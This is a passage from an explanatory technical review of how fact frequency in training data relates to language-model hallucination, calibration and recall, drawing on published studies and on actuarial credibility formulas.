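In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They started with word-pair models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film entries, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model can join the first half of one entry to the second half of another, which usually produces a false statement about a film.

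As the monofact rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. It rose only half as fast because the models also became less calibrated, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the monofact rate. This supports the direction of the relationship, but the monofact rate alone is a poor predictor of how many falsehoods a model will produce. The exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns did not try to turn the bound into an equation.

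They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by counting a small part of the training data twice, which left the original monofact rate unchanged. In this test, with 5,000 training entries, repeating 312 of them (about 6%) halved the hallucination rate in some cases. When they repeated all of the data, the effect disappeared, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

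The second set of experiments used transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Miao and Kearns took four small transformers that were already trained and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name and six other details, such as a birth date and an employer. When the monofact rate was about 28%, they trained T5-Small normally for two thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%.

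The result depended heavily on the type of model and the timing:

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | little effect on hallucination | fewer hallucinations, by up to 40% |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | 8% to 10% fewer hallucinations | more hallucinations |

Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four. Nearly all current chatbots share GPT-2's basic design, a single network that generates text from left to right, so the smaller improvement is probably the better guide to how much repetition would help them.

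### Fewer falsehoods from worse calibration

Miao and Kearns explain why making a model less calibrated makes it more truthful. Repeating facts in training makes the model overconfident about them. It then generates them more often and produces fewer low-probability statements, where rare truths and falsehoods look alike.

By a rough calculation, this could happen without the model learning anything more about the other facts. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times raises their share of the training examples from 5% to 34%, since 0.50/(0.50 + 0.95) = 0.34. If the model wrote freely about people in those proportions and got the repeated biographies right, its hallucination rate would fall by about a third. Much of the 40% could therefore come from a change in which people the model writes about.

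That helps little when someone asks about a particular obscure person, because the user then chooses the subject. Miao and Kearns also tested how T5-Small continued the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthday is". After the repetition, its error rate on this test dipped slightly and then stayed near its earlier level, while ordinary training kept reducing it. The researchers warn that a model might also keep bringing up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

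Judged by the insurer's formula, this kind of miscalibration makes a model worse, much as an insurer might report smaller errors only because it has stopped insuring unusual businesses. The experiments do show that a model's falsehoods depend on how much probability it gives to statements it can't check against anything it has learned, and that training can change this probability.

### Errors as failed classification

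In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues derive a more general limit from the problem of telling valid statements from errors. Take a test in which half of the statements come from the training source and the other half are random plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test if we count a statement as valid when the model's probability for it is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that

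error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − V/E − miscalibration

where V is the number of valid statements. The 2 is there because errors make up only half of the test. A false statement that the model wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/E in the model's output but only half of 1/E in the test.

The argument covers causes of error besides rarity. For example, an older type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two has no way to determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when "she" or "he" came earlier in the sentence. If the two sentences are equally common, the model gets at least half of them wrong, however often both appear in training, so a formula that depends only on n would be misleading.

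For arbitrary facts, the classification argument again uses the monofact rate to set a lower bound on the error rate, but with a much smaller correction for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. In the 2024 theorem with a δ of 1%, the term 3f/δ is therefore 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which makes the theorem almost useless for birthdays. The new theorem replaces this term with 2/364, about half a point. With 100 million training examples, a monofact rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate must be at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated program can keep the error rate to about 20%.

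The 2025 theorem also covers questions and training text that sometimes answers them with "I don't know". Such examples don't solve the problem, because a calibrated model gives that answer only about as often as the training text does. If the training text answers 5% of questions about birthdays with "I don't know", the model learns to do so at about the same rate, even though it lacks the answer to many more.

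### Giving up calibration is not enough

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that even if calibration forces a model to produce falsehoods, bad calibration alone isn't enough to avoid them. They define a model's *innovation rate* as the probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setup, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and very few are, so nearly all of a model's new statements are false, whatever its calibration. If a model gives 10% of its probability to unseen statements, and unseen statements outnumber truths by a million to one, then with 99% probability at least 9.999% of what it writes is false.

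The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it shows that a miscalibrated model avoids falsehoods only if it stops making new statements, and that more training text doesn't help if the innovation rate stays the same. Kalai and Vempala's earlier limit vanished as the text grew under the weaker of their sets of assumptions, so enough data might still have solved the problem.

Das and Srivastava repeated the biography experiment with simple models that predict each item from the one to four items before it. The innovation rate and the hallucination rate were identical, as expected when facts follow no pattern. They also trained models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the two rates stayed close. But there they counted a text as a hallucination if a judge didn't recognise it as a possible review. This measures whether the text makes sense more than whether it is true,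 so the result adds little evidence about facts.

### When a guess about the unseen can be right

Regularity is the assumption that fails most clearly in practice, because many unseen statements are much more plausible than others. A scientific discovery is by definition a true statement that was missing from the data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a *frontier* of plausible candidates to the theory. If each of a model's candidates has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes on average one discovery for every falsehood. If each has a 10% chance, it makes one discovery for every nine falsehoods.

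This chance is the wider average m under another name. For a calibrated model that remembers everything it has seen, the share of false statements is roughly

missing mass × (1 − m)

With a missing mass of 20%, this gives 19.9% for birthdays, where m is 1/365, but 10% for candidates that are right half the time. The Good-Turing estimate sets the total probability of unseen facts, and the quality of the wider average determines how much of that probability goes to true ones.

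Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to propose formulas for materials with given properties. They graded it on formulas added to a materials database after the training data ended. The model found the right formula within 16 attempts for 21.3% of the test materials when every set of chemical elements in the training data appeared more than once, and for 27.8% when every set appeared exactly once. Both versions of the training data had the same number of examples, and a further test showed that variety in the data did not fully explain the difference. A similar task with DNA sequences showed the same trend.

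On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, falsehoods rose along with discoveries. Training on the data three or five times removed the benefit of a high monofact rate, and calibration error then rose with that rate. These results fit the theory, but a "monofact" here was a set of elements that appeared once, such as iron and oxygen, rather than a fact. We may therefore learn more from the experiment about how to choose varied examples for learning a pattern than about isolated facts such as birthdays.

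### Models that can decline to answer

Despite these limits, a model doesn't have to guess. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what it can and otherwise replies "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

Such a program escapes the theorem because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. People who write "she was born on" nearly always continue with a date, so a model trained only to predict text has to do the same. Later training can teach it to decline instead, but this makes its output less like the text it was trained on, and so miscalibrated in the theorem's sense. Kalai and colleagues (2026) therefore expect models that have learned not to hallucinate to be poorly calibrated. But such a model's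 confidence in its answers can still be perfectly calibrated, and it needs good confidence estimates to decide when to decline, whatever threshold its developers set.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that language models must state falsehoods, but a language model can't simply check whether it contains an answer, as a database can. It has to estimate this from imperfect signals such as its answer probability, which is harder. It also needs to decline more often than the missing mass suggests. In the birthday example, 20% of new mentions concern birthdays that never appeared in the training data, and another 12% concern birthdays that appeared once. If one exposure is rarely enough for recall, the model lacks the answer in nearly 32% of cases.

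## How accuracy rises with mentions in real training data

How confident a model should be depends on r(n), the chance that it recalls a fact after n exposures. Lu and Zhang measured r(n) for small models and invented biographies, where they controlled n. For real facts, researchers have to count or estimate mentions in the training text, then check how accuracy changes with the count. Accuracy rises with mentions in nearly every such study, but much more gradually than n/(n + k).

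### Counting documents and page views

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that name both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that name both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter open model BLOOM rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on those with 10,000.

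Counting the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer gives only a rough measure of how much data covers the question. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. But counting mentions of only the subject or only the answer was worse. Neither count correlated with accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

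People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects weren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those with few, which the first model mostly got wrong anyway. Because the questions were the same both times, this is good evidence that the documents raise accuracy.

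Page views are much easier to collect than document counts. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions of 16 types, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. The correlation between the logarithm of popularity and answering correctly was about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3. For questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high and popularity made no difference, probably because models can often guess the country from a name. In the target for confidence, such questions have a high m, the chance that a guess is right.

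On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16% and GPT-3 got 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mostly gain knowledge of popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that size clearly helped with rare facts too, but they extrapolated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data. That is almost six million times the size of the largest model in their fit, so the extrapolation is weak evidence of how a real model of any size would perform.

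### Wrong answers and declined answers

Neither of these studies separated wrong answers from declined ones. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) told models to answer "unsure" when they lacked confidence. The researchers ranked subjects by popularity, using measures such as a film's number of votes on IMDb, and cut each ranking into three groups with equal total popularity. For films, the most popular group (the head) contained 767 titles and the least popular (the tail) about 7.5 million. The test has 18,171 questions, divided almost equally among the three groups.

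| Model | Group | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4 | Middle | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Middle | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 declined to answer far more often in the tail than in the head, so its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 63% to 54%. Llama 2 declined about equally often in all three groups, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 35% to 14%. A curve of accuracy against mentions therefore depends on when a model declines as well as on what it has learned.

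Newer models know much more about rare subjects. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) sorted about 1,300 factual questions into seven tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 67% of the sixth-tier questions, which Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, could not answer. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) found that the leading models encode nearly all the tested facts but fail to recall many of them.

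### Groups of facts and single facts

Frequency predicts accuracy much better for groups of facts than for single facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* covers the open model OLMo-7B's recall of 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.95 after 30,000 training steps and 0.93 after 400,000. Mallen and colleagues' highest correlation was only about 0.4, but they compared popularity with whether the model answered each question correctly. The probability of recall is an average over many facts with similar frequencies, which removes most of the differences between individual facts.

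The OLMo study also set a document cut-off for each language and predicted that the model would recall facts above it and fail on those below it. In English the best cut-off was 108 documents, and its predictions were right 82% of the time. But OLMo recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been right nearly as often. In a version of the test that left out facts written identically in several languages, the cut-off was right for 751 of 914 facts, and always predicting success would have been right for 747. Only 18 of those facts were below the cut-off, so the test provides very little evidence about rare facts in English.

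Most of the facts were rare in Arabic. OLMo recalled 210 of the 1,197, and all but one of those 210 were below the best cut-off. The study attributes most such cases to the model learning the fact in English and transferring it to Arabic. That is plausible, but many of the recalled facts concern continents and religions, which have few possible answers, so some may be lucky guesses.

Models can forget even facts that come up often in training. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that, over intervals of 20,000 training steps, models learned 8% of the facts that came up one to ten times in an interval and forgot 5.2% of those that came up more than a thousand times.

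### Scholarly references from 38 models

The most direct attempt to put model size and frequency into one formula uses scholarly references, which models often invent. For *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "energy", which had 8.6 million works in the public catalogue OpenAlex, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", which had 32. The models produced 8,913 references, and the automated service SourceVerify compared the title, authors, year, publisher and identifier of each with catalogues of real works.

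A reference gained points for each detail that matched the record and lost points for each that contradicted it. Smith and colleagues multiplied the result by a score for relevance to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1. Human reviewers agreed with SourceVerify on whether a reference was real in 94.4% of ratings, and the service never marked an invented reference as real. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, but the other four carried out this comparison without his ratings.

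For the main analysis they used 16 dense models, which apply all their parameters to every token, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and P is the number of parameters in billions. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. The paper doesn't state the unit of P next to the formula, but it lists model sizes in billions, and no other unit would work. If P were the full number of parameters, the formula would give a quality above 0.99 even for the smallest model, whose measured quality was 0.08.

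The fit accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Two of the Llama models have 70 billion parameters but averaged 0.61 and 0.45 in quality, so much of the quality depends on aspects of training that neither P nor S captures. A simpler score, based only on whether the title belongs to a real work, gave almost the same fit.

### Signal, noise and the three parts of the curve

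Smith and colleagues explain the formula by analogy with a weak radio signal. Suppose a network stores each fact as a direction in a space of N dimensions. If it stores more facts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. Two random directions overlap by about 1/√N, so retrieving one fact also picks up a little of the others. The model recalls a fact when that fact's signal is stronger than this noise. A larger model has less noise because it has more dimensions, and a fact that appears more often in the training data has a stronger signal.

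To get from single facts to a topic, they assume that frequencies follow a power law. The j-th most common fact in a topic then has a frequency proportional to S^δ / j^z. They take δ to be below 1, because new papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones. If a fact with frequency f has a signal of f^b, the model recalls every fact for which

(S^δ / j^z)^b > 1/√N

which means every fact down to a rank proportional to S^(δ/z) × N^(1/(2bz)). If N also grows as a power of P, the logarithm of the recalled share is a weighted sum of log P and log S. The final step puts this sum through the logistic function to keep quality between 0 and 1.

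The account explains why size and frequency can substitute for each other, but it doesn't establish the shape of the curve. Smith and colleagues chose the logistic function for convenience, and say their data are consistent with it but don't rule out other forms. They estimated z at 1.23 from the OpenAlex catalogue, but couldn't measure δ, b or the growth of N separately.

At the bottom of the curve, called the *floor*, models fill in a template. SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of that model's nine political science references were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B cited an author named Smith in all 24 topics.

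In the middle section, the *ramp*, models increasingly name real works but often get details wrong. The share of fully verified references was 30% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 63% with 70 billion and 72% with 405 billion. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median citation count of correctly recalled references was 2,419 for the 8-billion version and 806 for the 405-billion one.

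The shape of the fitted curve may explain why Mallen and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues disagreed about the effect of model size. On that curve, a model ten times as large would raise a quality score of 0.40 to 0.75, but would raise a rare topic's score of 0.02 only to 0.08. The rare topic's score quadruples, but the gain is only 6 percentage points.

The *ceiling* is at the top, where more size or data adds little. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, had an average quality of 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on dropout prevention, though the rounded coefficients printed above give about 33 trillion. These two topics make the effect of frequency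 look stronger than it was for this model, since the correlation between its quality and S across all 24 topics was only 0.02.

### What the reference study can't settle

The study is observational, and newer and larger models tend to have better training data, so the coefficient for P may include some of that improvement. References are also an unusual kind of fact, because they have a fixed format and scholarly works repeat them in bibliographies.

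The larger problem is that S counts the works on a topic, not the mentions of each work, so it also reflects how many right answers exist. A model asked for ten works on energy can choose from millions, while a model asked for ten on dropout prevention in rural areas can choose from only a few dozen. Even a model that remembered the same share of works on both topics would do better on the first request. The effect of S on quality therefore combines how well a model learns each reference with how many references it can choose from.

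### The credibility formula as a logistic curve

Smith and colleagues did not compare their fit with the credibility formula, but the two have the same form. Dividing the top and bottom of n/(n + k) by n gives

n/(n + k) = 1/(1 + k/n) = 1/(1 + e^−(ln n − ln k)) = σ(ln n − ln k)

The formula is therefore a logistic curve in the natural logarithm of n, with a slope of 1 and its midpoint at n = k. This means the odds, Z/(1 − Z), equal n/k, so doubling the data doubles the odds.

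The slope doesn't have to be 1. In *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, the actuary Ronald Richman suggests a more general curve with an exponent a:

Z = nᵃ/(nᵃ + kᵃ) = σ(a(ln n − ln k))

With a = 1 this is the ordinary formula. A smaller exponent flattens the curve but keeps its midpoint at k, because the odds are now (n/k)ᵃ. Richman proposed the curve to connect credibility theory with the power laws that describe how machine-learning models improve with data. In his experiments on motor insurance, the reducible part of one network's error shrank with an exponent of 0.41, so each doubling of the data reduced that part by about a quarter.

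Smith and colleagues used base-10 logarithms, so their coefficient of 0.46 for S converts to an exponent of 0.46/ln 10, or 0.20. With this exponent, doubling the number of works on a topic raises the odds by only 15%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, from 1/4 to 4. That takes 16 times as much data under the credibility formula, but 16⁵, or about a million, times as much with an exponent of 0.2.

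Dividing the change in log odds by the change in log n also gives an estimate of the exponent for other studies. The estimate in the row for Li's study uses the midpoint of each citation range on a log scale.

| Study | What n counts | Change in score | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Zhang, invented biographies | exposures to the fact | 20% at about 10, 80% at about 100 | 1.2 |
| Li, computer scientists | citations of the person's work | 16% at 100–499, 52% at 5,000–9,999 | 0.5 |
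| Smith and colleagues, references | works on the topic | fitted curve | 0.2 |
| Kandpal and colleagues, BLOOM-176B | documents naming subject and answer | 25% at 10, 55% at 10,000 | 0.2 |

Every value except the fitted one was calculated from only two points, so those values are approximate. Even so, the first row differs greatly from the others. The curve in the controlled experiment was slightly steeper than the credibility formula's, while the curves for real training data were much flatter. For BLOOM, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in the training text itself, so using a catalogue as a proxy can't be the only cause of the flatness.

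### Why pooling flattens the curve

Several steep curves can have a flat average. Suppose the recall of a fact with n mentions is n/(n + k), where k is 10 mentions for a third of all facts, 1,000 for another third and 100,000 for the rest. Someone who can't tell the three kinds of fact apart sees only the average of their curves.

| Mentions | All facts with k = 1,000 | Equal mix of k = 10, 1,000 and 100,000 | Exponent of 0.2, k = 1,000 |
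|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 17% | 28% |
| 100 | 9% | 33% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 67% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 83% | 72% |

The mix scores higher than the single curve at 10 mentions, because the model already recalls half of the easiest facts, and lower at 100,000 mentions, because the model still can't recall half of the hardest. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes about 5,000 times as many mentions for the mix, compared with 16 times as many for any single kind of fact.

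Li found that accuracy varied widely even among questions about subjects with articles in similar numbers of Wikipedia's language editions. For the most prominent subjects, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. Models were about 20 percentage points more accurate on journals' founding years than the journals' prominence would suggest, and 31 points less accurate on the founding years of towns and other places. Li's explanation is that every citation of an article names the journal, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its page. After controlling for citations, Li also found that models recognised 45% of computer scientists with distinctive names but only 23% of those with common East Asian names.

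Averaging also flattens the curve when model size varies instead of mentions. In Li's fourth tier, accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher for a model ten times as large, but the average over all seven tiers rose by only 16 points. Accuracy rises steeply at a different model size in each tier, so the average rises in almost a straight line. This pattern is partly a result of Li's method, which assigned questions to tiers by how large a model had to be to answer them.

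Pooling alone could produce an exponent of 0.2 only if facts differed extremely in k. If every fact had a slope of 1 and the logarithms of k followed a normal curve, k would have to differ from the median by a factor of more than 3,000 for about a third of all facts. Counting errors probably also contribute. When only a third of the counted documents contain the answer, two facts with the same count can have very different numbers of real exposures, which flattens the curve just as a difference in k would. In the study of references, the frequency of each work may also grow more slowly than S. If it grew as S^0.2, a slope of 1 for each work would appear as a slope of 0.2 for the topic. However, nobody has measured that exponent, and it can't explain the similar result for BLOOM.

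### A weight and a quality score

Z and accuracy are different quantities, so the flat curves don't refute the credibility formula. Z is a weight, and its slope is 1 because the variance of an average falls in proportion to 1/n. An estimate can be very accurate even when Z is zero. A quality score counts lucky guesses, gives partial credit for partly correct references and depends on which ten works the model names.

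The measurements are evidence about r(n), the recall curve in the target for confidence. If a model's confidence can depend only on the number of mentions, it should match the average recall over all facts with that number, so it should follow the flat curve even if each fact has a steep one. Using the steep formula n/(n + 1,000) would make the model underconfident about rare facts and overconfident about common ones. In the example with three kinds of fact, it would set confidence at 1% for facts with 10 mentions, when the model recalls 17% of them, and at 99% for facts with 100,000 mentions, when the model recalls 83%.

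A model that could recognise which kind of fact it was dealing with could use the right k for each kind, which would justify changing its confidence more quickly with n. Separate curves for birthplaces, founding years and references would be a start, much as an insurer might set a different k for each line of business.

### How the midpoint falls with model size

In the fitted curve, the value of S at which quality reaches one half plays the part of k. Setting the expression inside σ to zero gives

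log₁₀ k = (5.19 − 1.48 log₁₀ P) / 0.46

| Parameters | Works on a topic for a quality of one half |
|---|---|
| 24 billion | about 7 million |
| 70 billion | about 220,000 |
| 405 billion | about 800 |

Doubling the size of a model divides the midpoint k by about nine, because 1.48/0.46 is 3.2 and 2^3.2 is about 9. This fall looks dramatic because quality changes very slowly with the number of works, S, so even a modest gain in quality moves the midpoint a long way.

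For the same reason, the individual values of k are very uncertain. The gap in average quality between the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters corresponds to about a 26-fold difference in k, although the formula gives both a k of 220,000. Applying the formula to models outside the fit is even riskier. It gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a k of about 9 works, but the model scored below one half on the topic with 32 works. DeepSeek V4 Pro isn't a dense model, and Smith and colleagues note that models of its kind do worse than the formula predicts for their total size.

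A developer therefore needs a new k for every model, and can't assume that a newer model of the same size will have a lower k. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no significant improvement in factual recall over time after accounting for model size.

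## How many exposures a model needs to store and recall a fact

Frequently mentioned facts also differ from obscure ones in other ways. A famous chemist may have a more distinctive name than an unknown one, and pages about her colleagues may help a model guess where she was born. To isolate the effect of an extra exposure, researchers have to control how many times a model sees a fact, usually by using invented people.

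### Invented biographies

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li introduced the method in 2023. A program makes up thousands of people, each with a unique name and a few details such as a birth date, birthplace, university and employer. It picks every detail at random, so a model can't infer one from another. The program then writes biographies from sentence templates, and the researchers decide how often each person appears. To test recall, they give the trained model the start of a sentence, such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of", and check whether it continues with the right city.

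The people who appear once don't differ systematically from those who appear 256 times, so a difference in recall between the two groups must come from the number of exposures. We can't draw such a conclusion from counts of mentions in real text.

Lu and Zhang divided 20,000 invented people into nine equal groups, whose members each appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times in a billion tokens of training text. Biographies made up 7% of the text and ordinary web pages made up the rest. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures, which is about as steep as the rise in the credibility formula.

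The number of exposures needed is hard to generalise because the models had fewer than 100 million parameters and the test sentences came from the training templates, which probably makes recall easier. The other training data also matters. When Lu and Zhang trained a model of the same design on biographies alone, it recalled about half of the facts it had seen one to eight times.

### Slower learning with 4-bit arithmetic

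Developers can train models faster and more cheaply by rounding the numbers in most calculations to 4 bits instead of 16. They usually judge the result by validation loss, the average prediction penalty on text held back from training. Lu and Zhang found that this measure barely registers slower learning of rare facts:

| Training text | Increase in validation loss with 4-bit arithmetic | Exposures needed for the same recall |
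|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 0.5% | 1.32 times as many |
| Biographies in web text | 2% | 1.52 times as many |

The difference is hard to see in the loss because common facts get more weight. In the biographies-only text, half of the tokens that stated a fact belonged to people seen 256 times, whose facts both models had learned. The extra penalty on fact-stating tokens was eight times larger when every fact counted equally than when facts were weighted by frequency.

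In web text, the factor was about the same at 30%, 50% and 70% recall, so the curve shifted towards more exposures without changing shape. At the end of training, the gap was largest for facts seen 32 times, at 17 percentage points. Part of this gap came from answering the questions in 4-bit arithmetic. When both models answered in 16-bit arithmetic, the factors fell to 1.26 and 1.30.

### How much a model can store

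Models also have limited space for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model stores about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, since 2^8.5 is about 365. At 2 bits per parameter, the birthdays of eight billion people would fit into about 34 billion parameters, not counting the space for their names, and the largest open models have more than a trillion parameters.

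Li cites a different estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, and another that memorising all the facts in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Rounding a trained model's parameters can also remove knowledge. Lu and Zhang cite a fall from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to about 0.7 after rounding to 4 bits.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained models too briefly and tuned them too little. The team looked for the smallest transformer that could memorise a given number of random facts, showing it each fact up to 40,000 times. A transformer's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, up to 49,920 facts.

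This is weaker evidence about ordinary language models than it seems, because every person or thing in the test had its own token with its own trainable parameters. The vocabulary, and therefore the total number of parameters, grew with the number of facts. Ordinary models have a fixed vocabulary and build most names from shared tokens.

Even so, a large model probably has room for any particular obscure birthday, but it can't store everything in its training text. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters hold 250 gigabytes, while the open dataset Dolma alone takes up 11 terabytes. Much of that text is repetitive or predictable, but facts still have to share the model's capacity with everything else in it.

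### Thousands of exposures without recall

This competition can keep a model from learning a fact no matter how often the fact appears. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and varied the share of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the share was 25% or less, and its recall began to rise steadily only above 30%. When a model with 410 million parameters was trained on biographies of four times as many people, its recall was near zero at a 30% share and about 80% at a 40% share.

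Longer training didn't help much. With a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. This couldn't happen under the credibility formula, because n/(n + k) approaches one as n grows, for any k.

Gu and colleagues explain the result as a problem of packing a knapsack. Suppose a model can store M bits, and its average penalty on web text falls with M as C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. Using one more bit for web text then lowers the penalty by

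A × α × M^(−α−1)

Using that bit to store a fact lowers the penalty by roughly f, the fact's frequency in the training text. A model that minimises the total penalty therefore stores the fact only if f is above a threshold proportional to 1/M^(α+1). If all the biographies are equally common, they cross the threshold together, so recall rises abruptly.

In this account, the frequency of a fact matters as well as the number of exposures. That may explain why 100 exposures were enough in Lu and Zhang's experiment while 3,000 were too few in Gu and colleagues' long training run. Lu and Zhang used a billion tokens, so a person with 100 exposures appeared once every 10 million tokens. Gu and colleagues used 512 billion, so each person appeared only once every 170 million. Lu and Zhang's models rarely learned facts that were about as infrequent, appearing once every 125 million tokens. The two experiments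 differed in other ways, including the number of people, so the close match may be partly luck.

Gu and colleagues tested more directly whether only the number of exposures matters. If so, halving biographies' share of the training data would double the training needed to reach a given level of recall. This was roughly true for shares above 40%, but below that, the training needed grew much faster as the share fell.

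The theory predicts that removing some biographies from the training data can increase the total number of facts a model recalls, and the experiments confirmed this. When the 410-million-parameter model was learning almost none of the biographies, removing three quarters of them raised its recall to 23.5% of the facts in the full set. It learned nearly everything about the remaining people because each of them now appeared four times as often. Removing only 37.5% of the biographies left recall near zero.

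The theory also came close to predicting the effect of model size. The threshold frequency fell with model size M as 1/M^1.15, compared with the predicted 1/M^1.28, so doubling a model's size lowered the threshold by a factor of about 2.2. The curve in the references study by Smith and colleagues was much flatter, which implied a ninefold fall in k for the same doubling.

Real training text contains many kinds of facts, and Gu and colleagues expect them to have different thresholds. Many abrupt rises at different thresholds would look like one gradual rise when averaged together. The biographies also made up a far larger share of the training text than any single source normally does. Wikipedia, for example, accounts for less than 0.1% of the training tokens in the open model OLMo 2.

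### The plateau before learning

An exposure early in training may have little lasting effect. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a model with 44 million parameters as it learned invented biographies. The model quickly learned which details were common, such as the most frequent birthplaces. Its performance then plateaued for a long time before it began to connect particular people with their details. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

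During the plateau, the model was learning to use *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. It needs attention to draw on a person's name when predicting their birthplace. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, it learned without a plateau. They conclude that a model retains little from the data it sees before the plateau ends.

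Seeing data about one person can therefore help a model learn about another. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, probably because the model could develop the necessary attention patterns from the common cases. An insurer uses data on other groups only to estimate the wider average and k, whereas data on famous people can reduce the number of exposures a language model needs to learn about an obscure person.

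The same experiment produced hallucinations. During the plateau, the model's predictions for any person roughly matched the overall distribution of values. This is the right fallback for a person it has never seen, and corresponds to the wider average m. But as soon as the model learned about particular people, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data, instead of falling back fully on the wider average. It was less confident about them than about people it had seen, so its confidence still partly reflected coverage.

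### Other languages and later training

Seeing a fact in one language does very little to help a model recall it in another. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) mixed 2,048 invented facts into web text in two languages. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in varied wording. They compared how much an exposure in each language raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

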